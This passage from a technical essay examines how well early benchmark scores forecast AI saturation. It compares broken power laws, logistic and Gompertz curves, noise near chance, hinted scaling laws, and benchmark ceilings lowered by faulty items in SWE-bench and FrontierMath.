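Seven points are few for fitting this formula, which has six adjustable constants with one break. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that with enough breaks it can fit any smooth curve. The contest scored predictions of points outside the fit, where an overly flexible formula usually does badly, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the formula's success. Flexibility also gives the analyst more choices, such as how many breaks to use and which early points to discard, and the results can depend on how well the analyst makes them.

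Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) later tested the same formulas on the same 72 image tasks in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. The average log error was nearly the same for the broken law (0.0406) and M4 (0.0415). The broken law did better when its inventors, Caballero and colleagues, fitted it, with an average error of about 0.032 in their published results.

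On other data, the ranking changed with the type of curve:

| Curves | M4 | Broken law |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench (10 curves) | 0.0123 | 0.0164 |
| ColPret, training of large language models (192 curves) | 0.0410 | 0.0998 |
| Double descent, where error falls, rises and falls again (16 curves) | 0.0910 | 0.0468 |

On ColPret, the broken law performed worst of the five formulas and M4 performed best. M4 did poorly on double descent because it cannot describe a rising error rate.

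These results weaken the case for many breaks more than the case for separate exponents, because M4 also lets the two ends differ. They don't include a new test of M4 with α fixed at 1, so the six image models are still the most direct comparison with the logistic curve.

Lee and colleagues also offer some evidence that breaks are not just a product of flexible fitting. They trained a neural network on 1.6 million artificial learning curves to predict a range of likely continuations from the start of a real curve. Adding breaks to the artificial curves reduced the network's log error from 0.038 to 0.032 on the image tasks and from 0.032 to 0.027 on ColPret, but left it at 0.015 on language tasks. Nobody had to choose the number of breaks for each real curve, which removes one source of hindsight.

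Even this network has little information about a break before it happens. Lee and colleagues assumed that a curve that is falling when the data end will stay on its current course, because almost anything could happen at a future break. For artificial curves with breaks and no rising segments, they therefore always ended the visible part after the last break.

They point out that a flat stretch is ambiguous too, since the error may have reached its limit or may be about to drop. If the benchmark's chance score is known, a forecaster can usually tell which, because a flat line at that score means the models have not yet begun to improve. The forecaster still does not know when they will improve or how steeply.

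## Whether curves are symmetric: question difficulty and the choice of function

A benchmark score is an average over questions, so the shape of its curve depends partly on how hard the questions are. Suppose a system solves every question up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it. Each increase in its ability then raises its score by the share of questions in the range of difficulty it has newly covered. The first gains therefore depend on how the easy questions are distributed, while the distribution of the hard ones affects only the last gains.

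### Two tests with the same easy questions

An invented example with two tests of 100 questions each shows how this affects a forecast. A question's difficulty is the training compute a model needs to solve it. Within each group in the table, the difficulties are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

| Questions | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 easiest | 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP |
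| Next 50 | 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP |
| 20 hardest | 10^24 to 10^24.5 FLOP | 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP |

Tests A and B have identical scores up to 30%, which both reach at 10^23 FLOP. From there, reaching 90% takes 18 times as much compute on Test A and about 320 times as much on Test B. A forecaster who had every score up to 30% could not tell the tests apart, however precise the scores. Because the middle 50 questions also match, the scores don't diverge until 80%.

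Question difficulty need not be distributed symmetrically because, as *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out, designers pick questions to cover a range of difficulty instead of sampling them at random. The paper also describes a common pattern in which capable models solve most of a benchmark quickly, while a small "hard tail" of questions remains unsolved for much longer. That would make scores rise more slowly near the ceiling than near the floor, as on Test B. However, the paper cites two papers from 2021 for this pattern, which is weak evidence about the benchmarks of 2026.

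### Ability and difficulty, question by question

Real systems don't switch from failing a question to solving it at a sharp threshold. Item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse human tests, replaces the threshold with a probability that rises gradually with ability. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, apply it to language models:

score = average over all questions of σ(d(θ − z)).

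Here σ is the logistic function, θ is the model's ability, z is the question's difficulty, and d is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. Truong and colleagues found that θ rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

This is the single-slope model of Ho and colleagues, applied to individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. If every question had the same z and d, the benchmark would follow a logistic curve exactly. If only the difficulties vary, the curve is symmetric if and only if their spread is symmetric.

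Truong and colleagues also tested whether results on easy questions predict results on hard ones. They used 6,612 snapshots of models with up to a billion parameters, trained on 25 mixtures of data. They divided each of ten multiple-choice benchmarks into an easy and a hard set, estimated each model's ability from the easy set alone, and used that estimate to predict its curve on the hard set. They measured performance by the probability that the model assigned to the correct option. The predictions followed the real curves closely, both within a benchmark (OpenBookQA) and from one benchmark to a harder one (ARC Easy to ARC Challenge).

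This is weaker support for forecasting from early gains than it first appears, because the predictions also used the difficulty of every hard question, which Truong and colleagues had already estimated from other models' answers. Nobody has those estimates for a new benchmark whose hard questions no model can yet solve, and Truong and colleagues say that this limits their method to established benchmarks. A model's answers to easy questions can show how able it is, but a forecaster also needs to know how much harder the remaining questions are.

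One benchmark's spread of question difficulty is also a poor guide to another's. On Truong and colleagues' ability scale, the standard deviation of question difficulty was 0.55 for ARC Challenge and only 0.19 for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Part of this gap may come from the models, since all of a test's questions look about equally hard if small models mostly guess on it.

Other researchers have grouped questions by how their scores change with model size. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that on six datasets, performance on hard questions first fell as models grew and later rose, while performance on easy questions initially rose. These trends roughly cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat, then rose sharply once both groups were improving. In such cases, a flat start doesn't mean that the test lacks easy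 questions. This pattern may not be typical, since *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) finds that most tasks improve steadily with model size. The paper nevertheless concludes that tasks within one benchmark differ too much in difficulty for a single function to fit them all, and it sorts them into clusters with similar scaling before extrapolating.

### Four curves through the same early scores

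Most forecasters have only total scores, so their choice of function is in effect a guess about the distribution of question difficulty. Four S-curves are common. In each formula below, p is the normalised score and z = k(x − m), where x is the position on the horizontal axis, k is the slope and m sets the curve's position.

| Curve | Score p | Solved for z | Steepest at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log | 1 − exp(−e^z) | ln(−ln(1 − p)) | 63% |
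| Logistic | 1/(1 + e^(−z)) | ln(p/(1 − p)) | 50% |
| Probit | Φ(z) | Φ⁻¹(p) | 50% |
| Gompertz | exp(−e^(−z)) | −ln(−ln p) | 37% |

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a probit curve describes a test whose question difficulties follow a bell curve. The logistic curve corresponds to a very similar distribution with slightly heavier tails. A Gompertz curve implies a long tail of hard questions, and its mirror image, the complementary log-log curve, implies a long tail of easy ones. The complementary log-log curve is called a Weibull curve when the horizontal axis shows the underlying quantity instead of its logarithm.

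Suppose scores have risen from 10% to 30%, and call the distance this took on the horizontal axis one unit. Since z is a straight line in x, the distance from 30% to 90% is

(z at 90% − z at 30%) / (z at 30% − z at 10%).

For the Gompertz curve, z is −0.83 at 10%, −0.19 at 30% and 2.25 at 90%. The early rise covers 0.65 and the later one 2.44, so the later one takes 3.8 units. The same calculation for all four curves gives:

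| Curve | z at 10% | z at 30% | z at 90% | Units from 30% to 90% | Units from 90% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log | −2.25 | −1.03 | 0.83 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Logistic | −2.20 | −0.85 | 2.20 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Probit | −1.28 | −0.52 | 1.28 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Gompertz | −0.83 | −0.19 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

If going from 10% to 30% takes half an order of magnitude more compute, going from 30% to 90% takes about 6 times as much compute on the complementary log-log curve and about 76 times as much on the Gompertz curve.

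All four curves relate early gains to saturation, but by different rules. A forecaster who accepts that early gains predict saturation must still choose among these rules, and that choice can affect the forecast more than the measurements do.

More scores from the same range would barely help in choosing between the four curves. Halfway between the 10% and 30% points, the curves predict scores between 17.6% and 18.9%. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error of a score in that range is about 1.2 percentage points, nearly as large as the spread. The curves differ more in relative terms at lower scores. One unit before the 10% point, the Gompertz curve predicts a normalised score of 1.2% and the complementary log-log curve 3.1%, but guessing makes scores that low hard to measure on multiple-choice tests.

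### Attempts to tell the curves apart

Longer score histories should make the curves easier to tell apart, but so far they have not shown which one fits best. Krakauer used the Akaike information criterion (AIC) to compare the curves he fitted to record scores. AIC combines a curve's misfit with a penalty for each adjustable parameter. Lower values are better, and differences of less than about 2 mean little.

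| Benchmark | Points | Logistic | Gompertz | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 |
| HumanEval | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 |
| GSM8K | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 |
| MATH | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 |

The logistic and Gompertz curves never differ by more than 1.3 in AIC, even though some of these records run from low scores to nearly 90% or above. On MMLU the difference is 0.2, so the Gompertz curve is about 90% as well supported as the logistic one. Both S-curves have four parameters, which is a lot for MMLU's seven points. The standard correction for small samples would add at least 20 to their AIC on MMLU and much less to the straight line's, which would make the line the best fit. Krakauer describes most of his results as provisional because of the small sample.

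The same problem arose with a much larger dataset. For *EdgeBench* (2026), researchers at ByteDance's Seed group had AI agents work on 134 long tasks for at least 12 hours each. They averaged the best score so far on each task and plotted that average against the logarithm of elapsed time, which measures progress within a run rather than from one model to the next. The typical error was 0.390 points out of 100 for the logistic curve, 0.398 for the probit, 0.402 for the Gompertz and 0.404 for the Weibull. A straight line fit clearly worse, with an error of 0.717.

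The researchers let each S-curve have its own ceiling, so a curve with the wrong shape can still fit the scores if its ceiling is adjusted. Even the best agent averaged only 51 points after 12 hours. These scores therefore contain little information about how the last gains would arrive.

The ByteDance researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from the fit which curve is right, and they choose the logistic because of how they think agents learn. In their theory, a task consists of many small parts, and the parts an agent has solved help it solve the rest. If y is the share of the attainable score already earned, the rate of progress is proportional to y(1 − y), which produces a logistic curve. A Weibull curve would suit an agent that makes repeated independent attempts. To test that alternative, they ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks and compared one continuous 12-hour run with the best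 of six separate two-hour attempts. The continuous run averaged 43.0 points and the separate attempts 36.1, so accumulated experience evidently helped.

This is a reasonable argument for agents that build on their own work. It doesn't carry over easily to an ordinary benchmark, where solving one question usually doesn't help a model with the next. The researchers associate the probit curve with a sweep through questions of varying difficulty, and they reject that explanation for their agents. The explanation seems to fit ordinary benchmarks better, although the difficulties need not follow a bell curve.

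Their theory also shows why an average of logistic curves need not be logistic. If half the tasks are finished and the other half have not begun, the average score is 50%, where a logistic curve is steepest, but the actual score is flat. Tasks can also differ in speed. A slope fitted to the early scores would then mostly reflect the fast tasks, although the later gains come mostly from the slow ones.

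Some evidence does favour a particular asymmetric curve. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They kept the ratio of training data to model size fixed and found that a simple formula described the normalised score Q as a function of training compute C:

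−ln Q = A/C^α.

They call this a power law in log accuracy. Solving for Q shows that it is a Gompertz curve in log compute:

Q = exp(−A·C^(−α)) = exp(−e^(−α(ln C − m))), where m = (ln A)/α.

Fogelson and colleagues derived the same formula from theory, but Krajewski and colleagues reached it by looking for a simple function that fit their data. They rejected an ordinary power law because scores on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag first accelerated and then slowed, and a power law can't produce that S-shape. They leave open whether a mixture of question difficulties explains their formula.

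To test it, they fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6×10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The formula's average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a broken power law with one break. Each was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks. The broken power law had matched the scores used for fitting more closely, so a better fit didn't lead to better forecasts here.

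The experiment shows that a Gompertz curve can forecast well, but not that it beats a symmetric one, because Krajewski and colleagues didn't compare it with a logistic curve in log compute. They left out scores less than five points above chance, which removes the start of the curve, where a Gompertz shape is most distinctive. They also did little testing of the upper end. The ratio of absolute to relative errors implies that the larger models averaged above 90% only on SciQ, a set of science questions. The formula assumes a ceiling of 100%, though an appendix relaxes this.

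A more direct check on symmetry is whether the logit's slope stays constant as models improve, as a logistic curve requires. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) provide the numbers for this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, a study mainly of why some companies' models do better than others. They studied scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for models released between late 2022 and early 2025. For 122 models from major developers, they also estimated the slope separately below and above the median training compute, allowing for differences between companies and release periods.

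The logit rose by 1.10 (standard error 0.24) per order of magnitude of compute among the smaller models and by 0.47 (standard error 0.12) among the larger ones. Going from 50% to 90% would take 2.0 orders of magnitude of compute at the first rate and 4.7 at the second. A forecaster who fitted a logistic curve to the smaller models would therefore have expected saturation much too soon.

A long tail of hard questions would produce a decline like this, and so would a ceiling below 100%. A Gompertz curve probably can't explain all of it. On that curve, the slope of the logit falls by a factor of about 2.3 between scores of 10% and 80%. That is roughly the drop Mertens and colleagues found, but the scores of their two groups of models were probably closer together than 10% and 80%. Measurement error may explain some of the rest. The training compute of several large proprietary models has only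 been estimated by outsiders, and random errors in those estimates would make the slope among the larger models look shallower than it is. Mertens and colleagues consider the logistic curve a good fit to the full set of 809 models.

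## How much information scores near chance contain

Scores near chance can fail to predict saturation for two reasons. Early progress may be unrelated to late progress, for example because progress follows a new power law after a break. Or early progress may be informative but too small for the benchmark to register. Measuring the same small models more finely should improve the forecast if the benchmark is missing informative progress, but it won't help much if early and late progress are unrelated, as in the four-digit addition experiment.

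### Sampling error and the fitted slope

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions with four options each. The score of a model that guesses has a standard error of

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 198) ≈ 0.031,

or about 3 percentage points. Two guessing models will differ by more than 4 points in about a third of comparisons.

An error of this size can make a fitted slope badly wrong. Suppose two models have true normalised scores of 5% and 10% (raw scores of 28.75% and 32.5%), and the better one used half an order of magnitude more compute. The true slope of the logit is then about 1.5 per order of magnitude of compute. The table shows what a forecaster would conclude if the better model's score were exact and the weaker model's score were off by one standard error, or about six questions.

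| Measured score of the weaker model | Fitted slope | Orders of magnitude from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 25.5% (six questions too few) | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| 28.75% (correct) | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 32.0% (six questions too many) | 0.16 | 27 |

The same luck matters much less in the middle of the curve. One standard error moves the logit by about 0.2 at a normalised score of 50%, compared with roughly 0.9 at 5%. With only these two models, the test would need about 9,400 questions to reduce the standard error of the slope to a fifth of the slope itself. Adding models to the fit also helps, and so does having each model answer every question many times, which averages out lucky guesses.

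Tests with open answers have a chance floor close to zero, but they often can't distinguish between very weak models. On 256 problems, a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will almost always score zero, and one that succeeds ten times as often usually will too. A score of zero rules out success rates above about 1.2% but gives almost no information about how far below that the model's rate is.

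### Successive gains on the same task

*Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* (Vance, 2022), a forum post from May 2022, appeared to show that early gains contain no information about later ones. It used task-by-task results from three families of language models, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla and Google's PaLM, to test whether tasks that improved quickly from a small model to a medium one also improved quickly from the medium model to a large one. For Gopher, the correlation between the gain up to 7 billion parameters and the gain from 7 billion to 280 billion was about zero, both on BIG-Bench and on MMLU's subject tests. For PaLM, the first gain explained only 4% of the variance in the second.

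Several commenters blamed noise. Luck in the medium model's score raises the first gain and lowers the second by the same amount, which is a form of regression to the mean. If each score has independent noise with variance s² and the true gains have covariance v, then

covariance of the measured gains = v − s².

Scores that are pure noise give a correlation of −0.5. Vance therefore replied that noise should make the correlation negative, as it did among the smallest Gopher models, and was unlikely to cancel a positive correlation exactly every time. One commenter argued instead that if noise pushes the correlation below zero, a correlation of zero means some real signal is offsetting it.

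Vance's reply also overstates how negative the correlation should be. Suppose both smaller models are guessing, noise has a standard deviation of 4 points (about right for a test of 100 questions), and the gains to the large model vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 15 points. The expected correlation is only −0.19. With 60 tasks, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.13, so −0.19 would be hard to tell from zero.

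Other commenters pointed out that regular S-curves could also produce the result. Suppose two tasks follow the same logistic curve, but one is a step ahead. The task that is behind goes from 5% to 27% to 73%, and the one ahead goes from 27% to 73% to 95%. The task with the smaller first gain has the larger second gain.

Logits remove this effect, and Vance still found no correlation after switching to them. But Vance set the floor for MMLU at 14%, the lowest score of any model on any task, although guessing scores 25%. A model that had learned nothing therefore counted as having made some progress. Switching to logits also can't recover a signal that the smaller models' scores don't contain. PaLM's medium model scored well above chance on many tasks, and one commenter thought its gains did look positively correlated, especially in logits.

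The post is therefore weak evidence that early and late progress are unrelated. It does show that two or three widely spaced models are not enough to forecast an individual task when the smaller ones score near chance.

Later studies had more models per task, but the results were still often irregular. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study of language models trained at different scales. Scores followed a simple formula, linear in a transformation of the model's loss, on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores fell with scale, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising sharply.

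That 39% is not the success rate of S-curves, because Lourie and colleagues count tasks with a sharp rise as irregular. They say a sigmoid describes these tasks better than their formula does, but such curves are difficult to extrapolate. This is a fair choice for a study of forecasting, but it groups tasks that follow no smooth curve with tasks whose curve is hard to see early.

Some of the irregularity also comes from how researchers measure performance. Lourie and colleagues compared the 2024 results with those of another group that had tested models on some of the same tasks. The second group's models showed no trend on BoolQ because their losses covered too narrow a range, but a trend appeared across the wider range in the 2024 study. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, improved smoothly in the second group's results but not in the 2024 study,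 which used fewer answer options. Lourie and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to current practice and think better measurement may overcome some of these problems.

### Sampling until a model succeeds

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, PassUntil, which samples a model's answers to a question until one or two are correct, up to about 100,000 attempts. If the first correct answer comes on attempt 5,000, the estimated success rate is 0.02%, which an ordinary test would almost certainly record as zero.

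They trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and found success rates as low as about 1 in 100,000, which improved steadily with size. The rates followed

success rate = exp(−c·N^(−α)),

where N is the number of parameters. This is the Gompertz curve that Krajewski and colleagues later fitted to benchmark scores, with model size in place of compute.

Hu and colleagues then used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the largest model's performance. They fitted the curve either to the average success rate or to each question separately.

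| Task (model series) | Actual success rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast from each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (1) | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval (2) | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding (2) | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie (2) | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

Two of these rates are so low that a test of a few hundred questions would usually record at most one success. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a score can stay flat despite steady progress. It is a modest test of forecasting, because the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the second largest. It doesn't test the upper part of the curve, because no success rate exceeded 6%.

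The same experiment produced evidence that early and late rates can differ even when the measurement is fine enough. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks, each with only 20 questions, in which a model must infer an unusual rule from examples. On five of them, α increased as the models grew, so a curve fitted to the smaller models would have predicted too little progress. On the other three, some of the smallest models had no measurable successes, even after 100,000 attempts.

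Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain two mechanisms for solving a task, each with its own α. If the more successful mechanism determines the result, the one with the larger α eventually becomes the more successful, and progress speeds up. The early scores would then reflect a mechanism that larger models no longer rely on. If a task instead requires several steps to all succeed, the step that improves most slowly eventually limits the result, and progress slows down. The two-mechanism curve fitted the data better than a single-mechanism curve, but this is weak support because the two-mechanism curve also has more adjustable constants.

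PassUntil doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, because any model soon guesses the correct answer.

### Forecasts from easy and hard questions

For multiple-choice tests, researchers can replace accuracy with the probability that a model assigns to the correct option. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* reports that opposite trends on easy and hard questions can cancel out while scores are near chance, and uses this probability to forecast the sharp rise that follows.

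The method, called Slice-and-Sandwich, sorts questions into three groups by how well small models do on them. It fits one polynomial to the easy group and another to the hard group, using only models below the point where accuracy takes off. It then extends both curves, averages them to get a forecast, and converts the forecast back to accuracy using a straight line also estimated from the small models. On MMLU, this predicted the coming rise, while a sigmoid fitted to the same models' accuracy missed it. On a set of arithmetic problems, the sigmoid's forecast was decent but didn't capture the acceleration.

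The result suggests that models near chance can differ in ways that don't show up in their total scores. However, the forecasts benefited from hindsight. The researchers located the take-off point by eye on the full accuracy curve, and they chose the degrees of the polynomials (five for easy questions and two for hard ones) after seeing the typical trends. A forecaster with a new benchmark would have neither advantage. Polynomials also don't level off at a ceiling, so the method can predict the start of a rise but not saturation.

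### Hinted scaling laws

A more recent approach gradually makes the benchmark easier until even the small models score above zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) does this in three ways. Truncation shows a model the first part of a worked solution, with the final answer removed. Masking shows it the whole solution with some words hidden at random. Logit mixing combines the model's next-token predictions with those of a stronger teacher model. In each case, the hint level H sets the amount of help, and H = 0 is the original benchmark.

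Delphi is a set of models trained with 3×10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. Without hints, these models score close to zero on GSM8K until about 10^22 FLOP. When the prompt includes half of the words in the solution, with the rest masked, every model from 9×10^18 FLOP upwards scores above 7%.

van Adrichem and colleagues then fit one formula to all the models and all the hint levels together:

score = max(F, L + (A − L)·σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)).

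Here σ is the logistic function and C is the logarithm of training compute or model size. F is a floor on the score, L and A are the lower and upper limits of the S-curve, and β₃ sets its position. The coefficients β₁ and β₂ are the effects of scale and hints. Setting H to 0 gives the forecast for the original benchmark.

The forecast depends on the assumption that, above the floor, one unit of hint is worth β₂/β₁ orders of magnitude of scale at any score. A small model with a large hint can then stand in for a large model with none, so the forecaster can measure β₁ on hinted scores, away from the floor. Van Adrichem and colleagues compare this to Jones's use of small Hex boards to predict results on large ones. The method still assumes that one slope governs the whole curve.

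The assumption was approximately right for these models. With masking or truncation, the joint formula missed the measured scores by just over 3 percentage points on average, while separate curves for each hint level and model size missed by less than 2. For Delphi, the largest departures were near the floor.

The forecasts were much better than those from unhinted scores. Besides Delphi, van Adrichem and colleagues tested four families of publicly released models on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and on a subset of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very difficult questions. The median error in predicting the score of a family's largest model was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a plain sigmoid fitted to the same models without hints. On GSM8K, the 10^23 FLOP model scored 25.9%. Logit mixing predicted this score to within 3 points using models trained with at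 most 10^20 FLOP. The plain sigmoid was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the fit included models of up to 10^22 FLOP.

The plain sigmoid failed worst on AIME. It predicted from the two smallest Qwen2.5 models that the 32-billion-parameter version would score nearly 100%, but the true score was 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

The plain sigmoid is a weak baseline in such cases because scores near zero barely constrain it. A forecast of zero for the largest model would also have missed by 12 points on Qwen2.5 and by 26 on GSM8K. Hints clearly beat this forecast too, but by much less than they beat the sigmoid.

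Variation between training runs can hide a trend even when models receive hints and sampling error is small. The Delphi forecasts with logit mixing used three separately trained models at most compute levels, and their average error was 3.3 points across nine choices of which models to include in the fit. With one model per level, the average error rose to 10.2 points.

Two controls help show where the useful information comes from. In one, a model received the correct answer outright with probability H. This makes the benchmark easier, but two models that score zero without help still get identical scores, and the forecasts were very poor. A hint is useful for forecasting only if a more capable model can do more with it.

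The other control scored each Delphi model on how well it predicted the text of the worked solutions. This score can keep improving while accuracy is near zero. The forecast still put the largest model's accuracy close to zero and missed by 16 to 24 points. The small models' text scores improved, but their near-zero accuracies did not show how those gains would translate into correct answers. Adding stronger outside models showed this relationship, but then small errors in the predicted text score led to large errors in predicted accuracy.

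Near-zero scores can be misleading even when they are measured precisely. On HLE, with 1,024 attempts per question, Qwen2.5 scored 2.6% with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.4% with 32 billion. Sampling error is too small to explain the difference, so for these models, near-zero scores don't rise with size.

### How high the held-out scores went

Hints help predict when scores on a benchmark will start to rise, but these results provide little evidence about saturation. In van Adrichem and colleagues' main comparison, the largest models with listed scores reached between 11% and 26%. Forecasting scores in that range tests predictions of where the curve starts to rise and how steep it is at first.

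The fitted upper limit, A, does not necessarily equal the benchmark's ceiling. In logit mixing, all models approach the teacher's accuracy as the hint grows, so A mainly reflects that accuracy. This hardly affects a forecast of a 26% score, but it could badly distort a forecast of when scores will reach 90%.

Van Adrichem and colleagues' main comparison excludes families whose models all scored above zero without hints. One of these, Qwen3 on AIME, does reach higher scores, which allow a simple check of whether one slope governs the whole curve. The table compares its listed scores with a logistic and a Gompertz curve, each drawn through the two smallest models, with a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%.

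| Parameters (billions) | Actual score | Logistic curve | Gompertz curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 12.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| 1.7 | 37.3% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| 4 | 64.5% | 65% | 58% |
| 8 | 68.1% | 82% | 72% |
| 14 | 72.2% | 91% | 80% |
| 32 | 75.1% | 97% | 88% |

The logistic curve predicts the 4-billion-parameter model's score almost perfectly but misses by a growing margin for larger models. The Gompertz curve does better for the three largest models but is still 13 points too high for the largest. Noise can't explain these misses, because each score averages 128 attempts at each of 60 problems, which gives a sampling error of less than one point.

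As with the MMLU-Pro scores, a low ceiling or a group of much harder problems could explain the slowdown. Differences in how the Qwen3 models were trained could also explain it, since only Delphi, of the five model families that van Adrichem and colleagues studied, was explicitly built as a series with a single data recipe. If the smaller Qwen3 models benefited more from their training methods than the larger ones did, scores would flatten with size even on a benchmark where much higher scores were possible.

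## What sets the ceiling and the pace near it

Errors in a test's answer key lower a strong model's score more than a weak one's. If 8% of the answers in the key are wrong and the errors fall at random, a model that should score 10% scores about 9.2%, and a perfect model scores 92%. On most tests, the 0.8-point loss is smaller than the sampling error, but the 8-point loss keeps the curve from rising above 92%. A few very hard questions or a change in training methods can also bend the end of a curve while barely affecting its start. Any of these could explain why the Qwen3 models' scores on AIME flattened out at about 75%.

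### How a misjudged ceiling changes a forecast

On a logistic curve with a floor of zero, equal steps along the horizontal axis multiply the ratio score / (ceiling − score) by the same factor. Suppose scores have risen from 10% to 30%, and count that distance along the axis as one unit, as in the earlier comparison of S-curves. If the ceiling is 100%, the ratio has risen from 10/90 to 30/70 and must reach 90/10 for the score to reach 90%. If the ceiling is 92%, the ratio has risen from 10/82 to 30/62 and must reach 90/2 for the same score.

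| Ceiling | Ratio at 10% | Ratio at 30% | Ratio at 90% | Units from 30% to 90% | Extra compute, if one unit is half an order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.11 | 0.43 | 9 | 2.3 | 13 times |
| 94% | 0.12 | 0.47 | 22.5 | 2.8 | 26 times |
| 92% | 0.12 | 0.48 | 45 | 3.3 | 44 times |

The two lower ceilings are Krakauer's estimates for MMLU and GPQA Diamond. If the ceiling is 90% or less, scores never reach 90%.

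The early scores can't show which row applies. Halfway between the 10% and 30% points, the curve with a 100% ceiling predicts a score of 17.9%, and the curve with a 92% ceiling predicts 18.0%. A test would need roughly 300,000 questions just to make its standard error as small as that difference.

Most of the extra distance comes from defining saturation as a fixed score of 90%. If saturation instead means reaching 90% of the ceiling, it is 2.1 units away for a ceiling of 92% and 2.3 units away for a ceiling of 100%. So if the curve is logistic, early scores can show roughly when it will flatten, but not at what height.

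### Faulty questions in three benchmarks

In 2026, reviewers checked three prominent benchmarks for faulty problems and found many more than their creators had expected.

| Benchmark | Problems in the full set | Problems reviewers found faulty | Share of the full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 82 | 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro (public part) | 731 | 200 to 249 | 27% to 34% |
| FrontierMath (all tiers) | 350 | 147 | 42% |

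SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of a real software bug and grades its fix with tests that the model can't see. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. When the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI checked whether the models or the problems were limiting the score. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82, which is 59.4% of the problems audited and 16% of the full benchmark.

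The most common fault was a test that required a detail missing from the description. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix fails if it gives the function another name.

If no model could solve any of the 82 problems, the ceiling would be 83.6%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required and the description didn't, along with the software version that had introduced it. If all 31 are among the 82, the ceiling for a model with that knowledge is at least 89.8%. The highest attainable score therefore depends partly on what a model has seen in training. For some problems, OpenAI also got its own models and those of two other companies to reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description.

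OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 of these broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation.

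The best model had already scored 80.3%, above the ceiling of about 70% that would apply if models failed every faulty task. Part of the explanation is that some tests are too lenient and pass incomplete fixes. This was the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. Even if models could pass all of those tasks, the ceiling would be only 75% to 77%. Models must therefore have passed some tasks that reviewers considered too strict, vague or misleading, either by guessing well or by remembering the original code. An audit of this kind counts faulty tasks, but a forecaster must also estimate how many of them a model can pass.

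FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written by experts, shows how far off an early estimate of the ceiling can be. Epoch AI rechecked a random sample and reported errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Tier 4, the hardest group, was slightly less affected, with 19 faulty problems out of 50.

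If models lost the point on every problem with an error, the first estimate implied a ceiling of 95% and the last implied 58%. The true ceiling was probably somewhat above 58%, since not every error changes the answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes one that did, in the statement of a public problem that several models had answered correctly as written.

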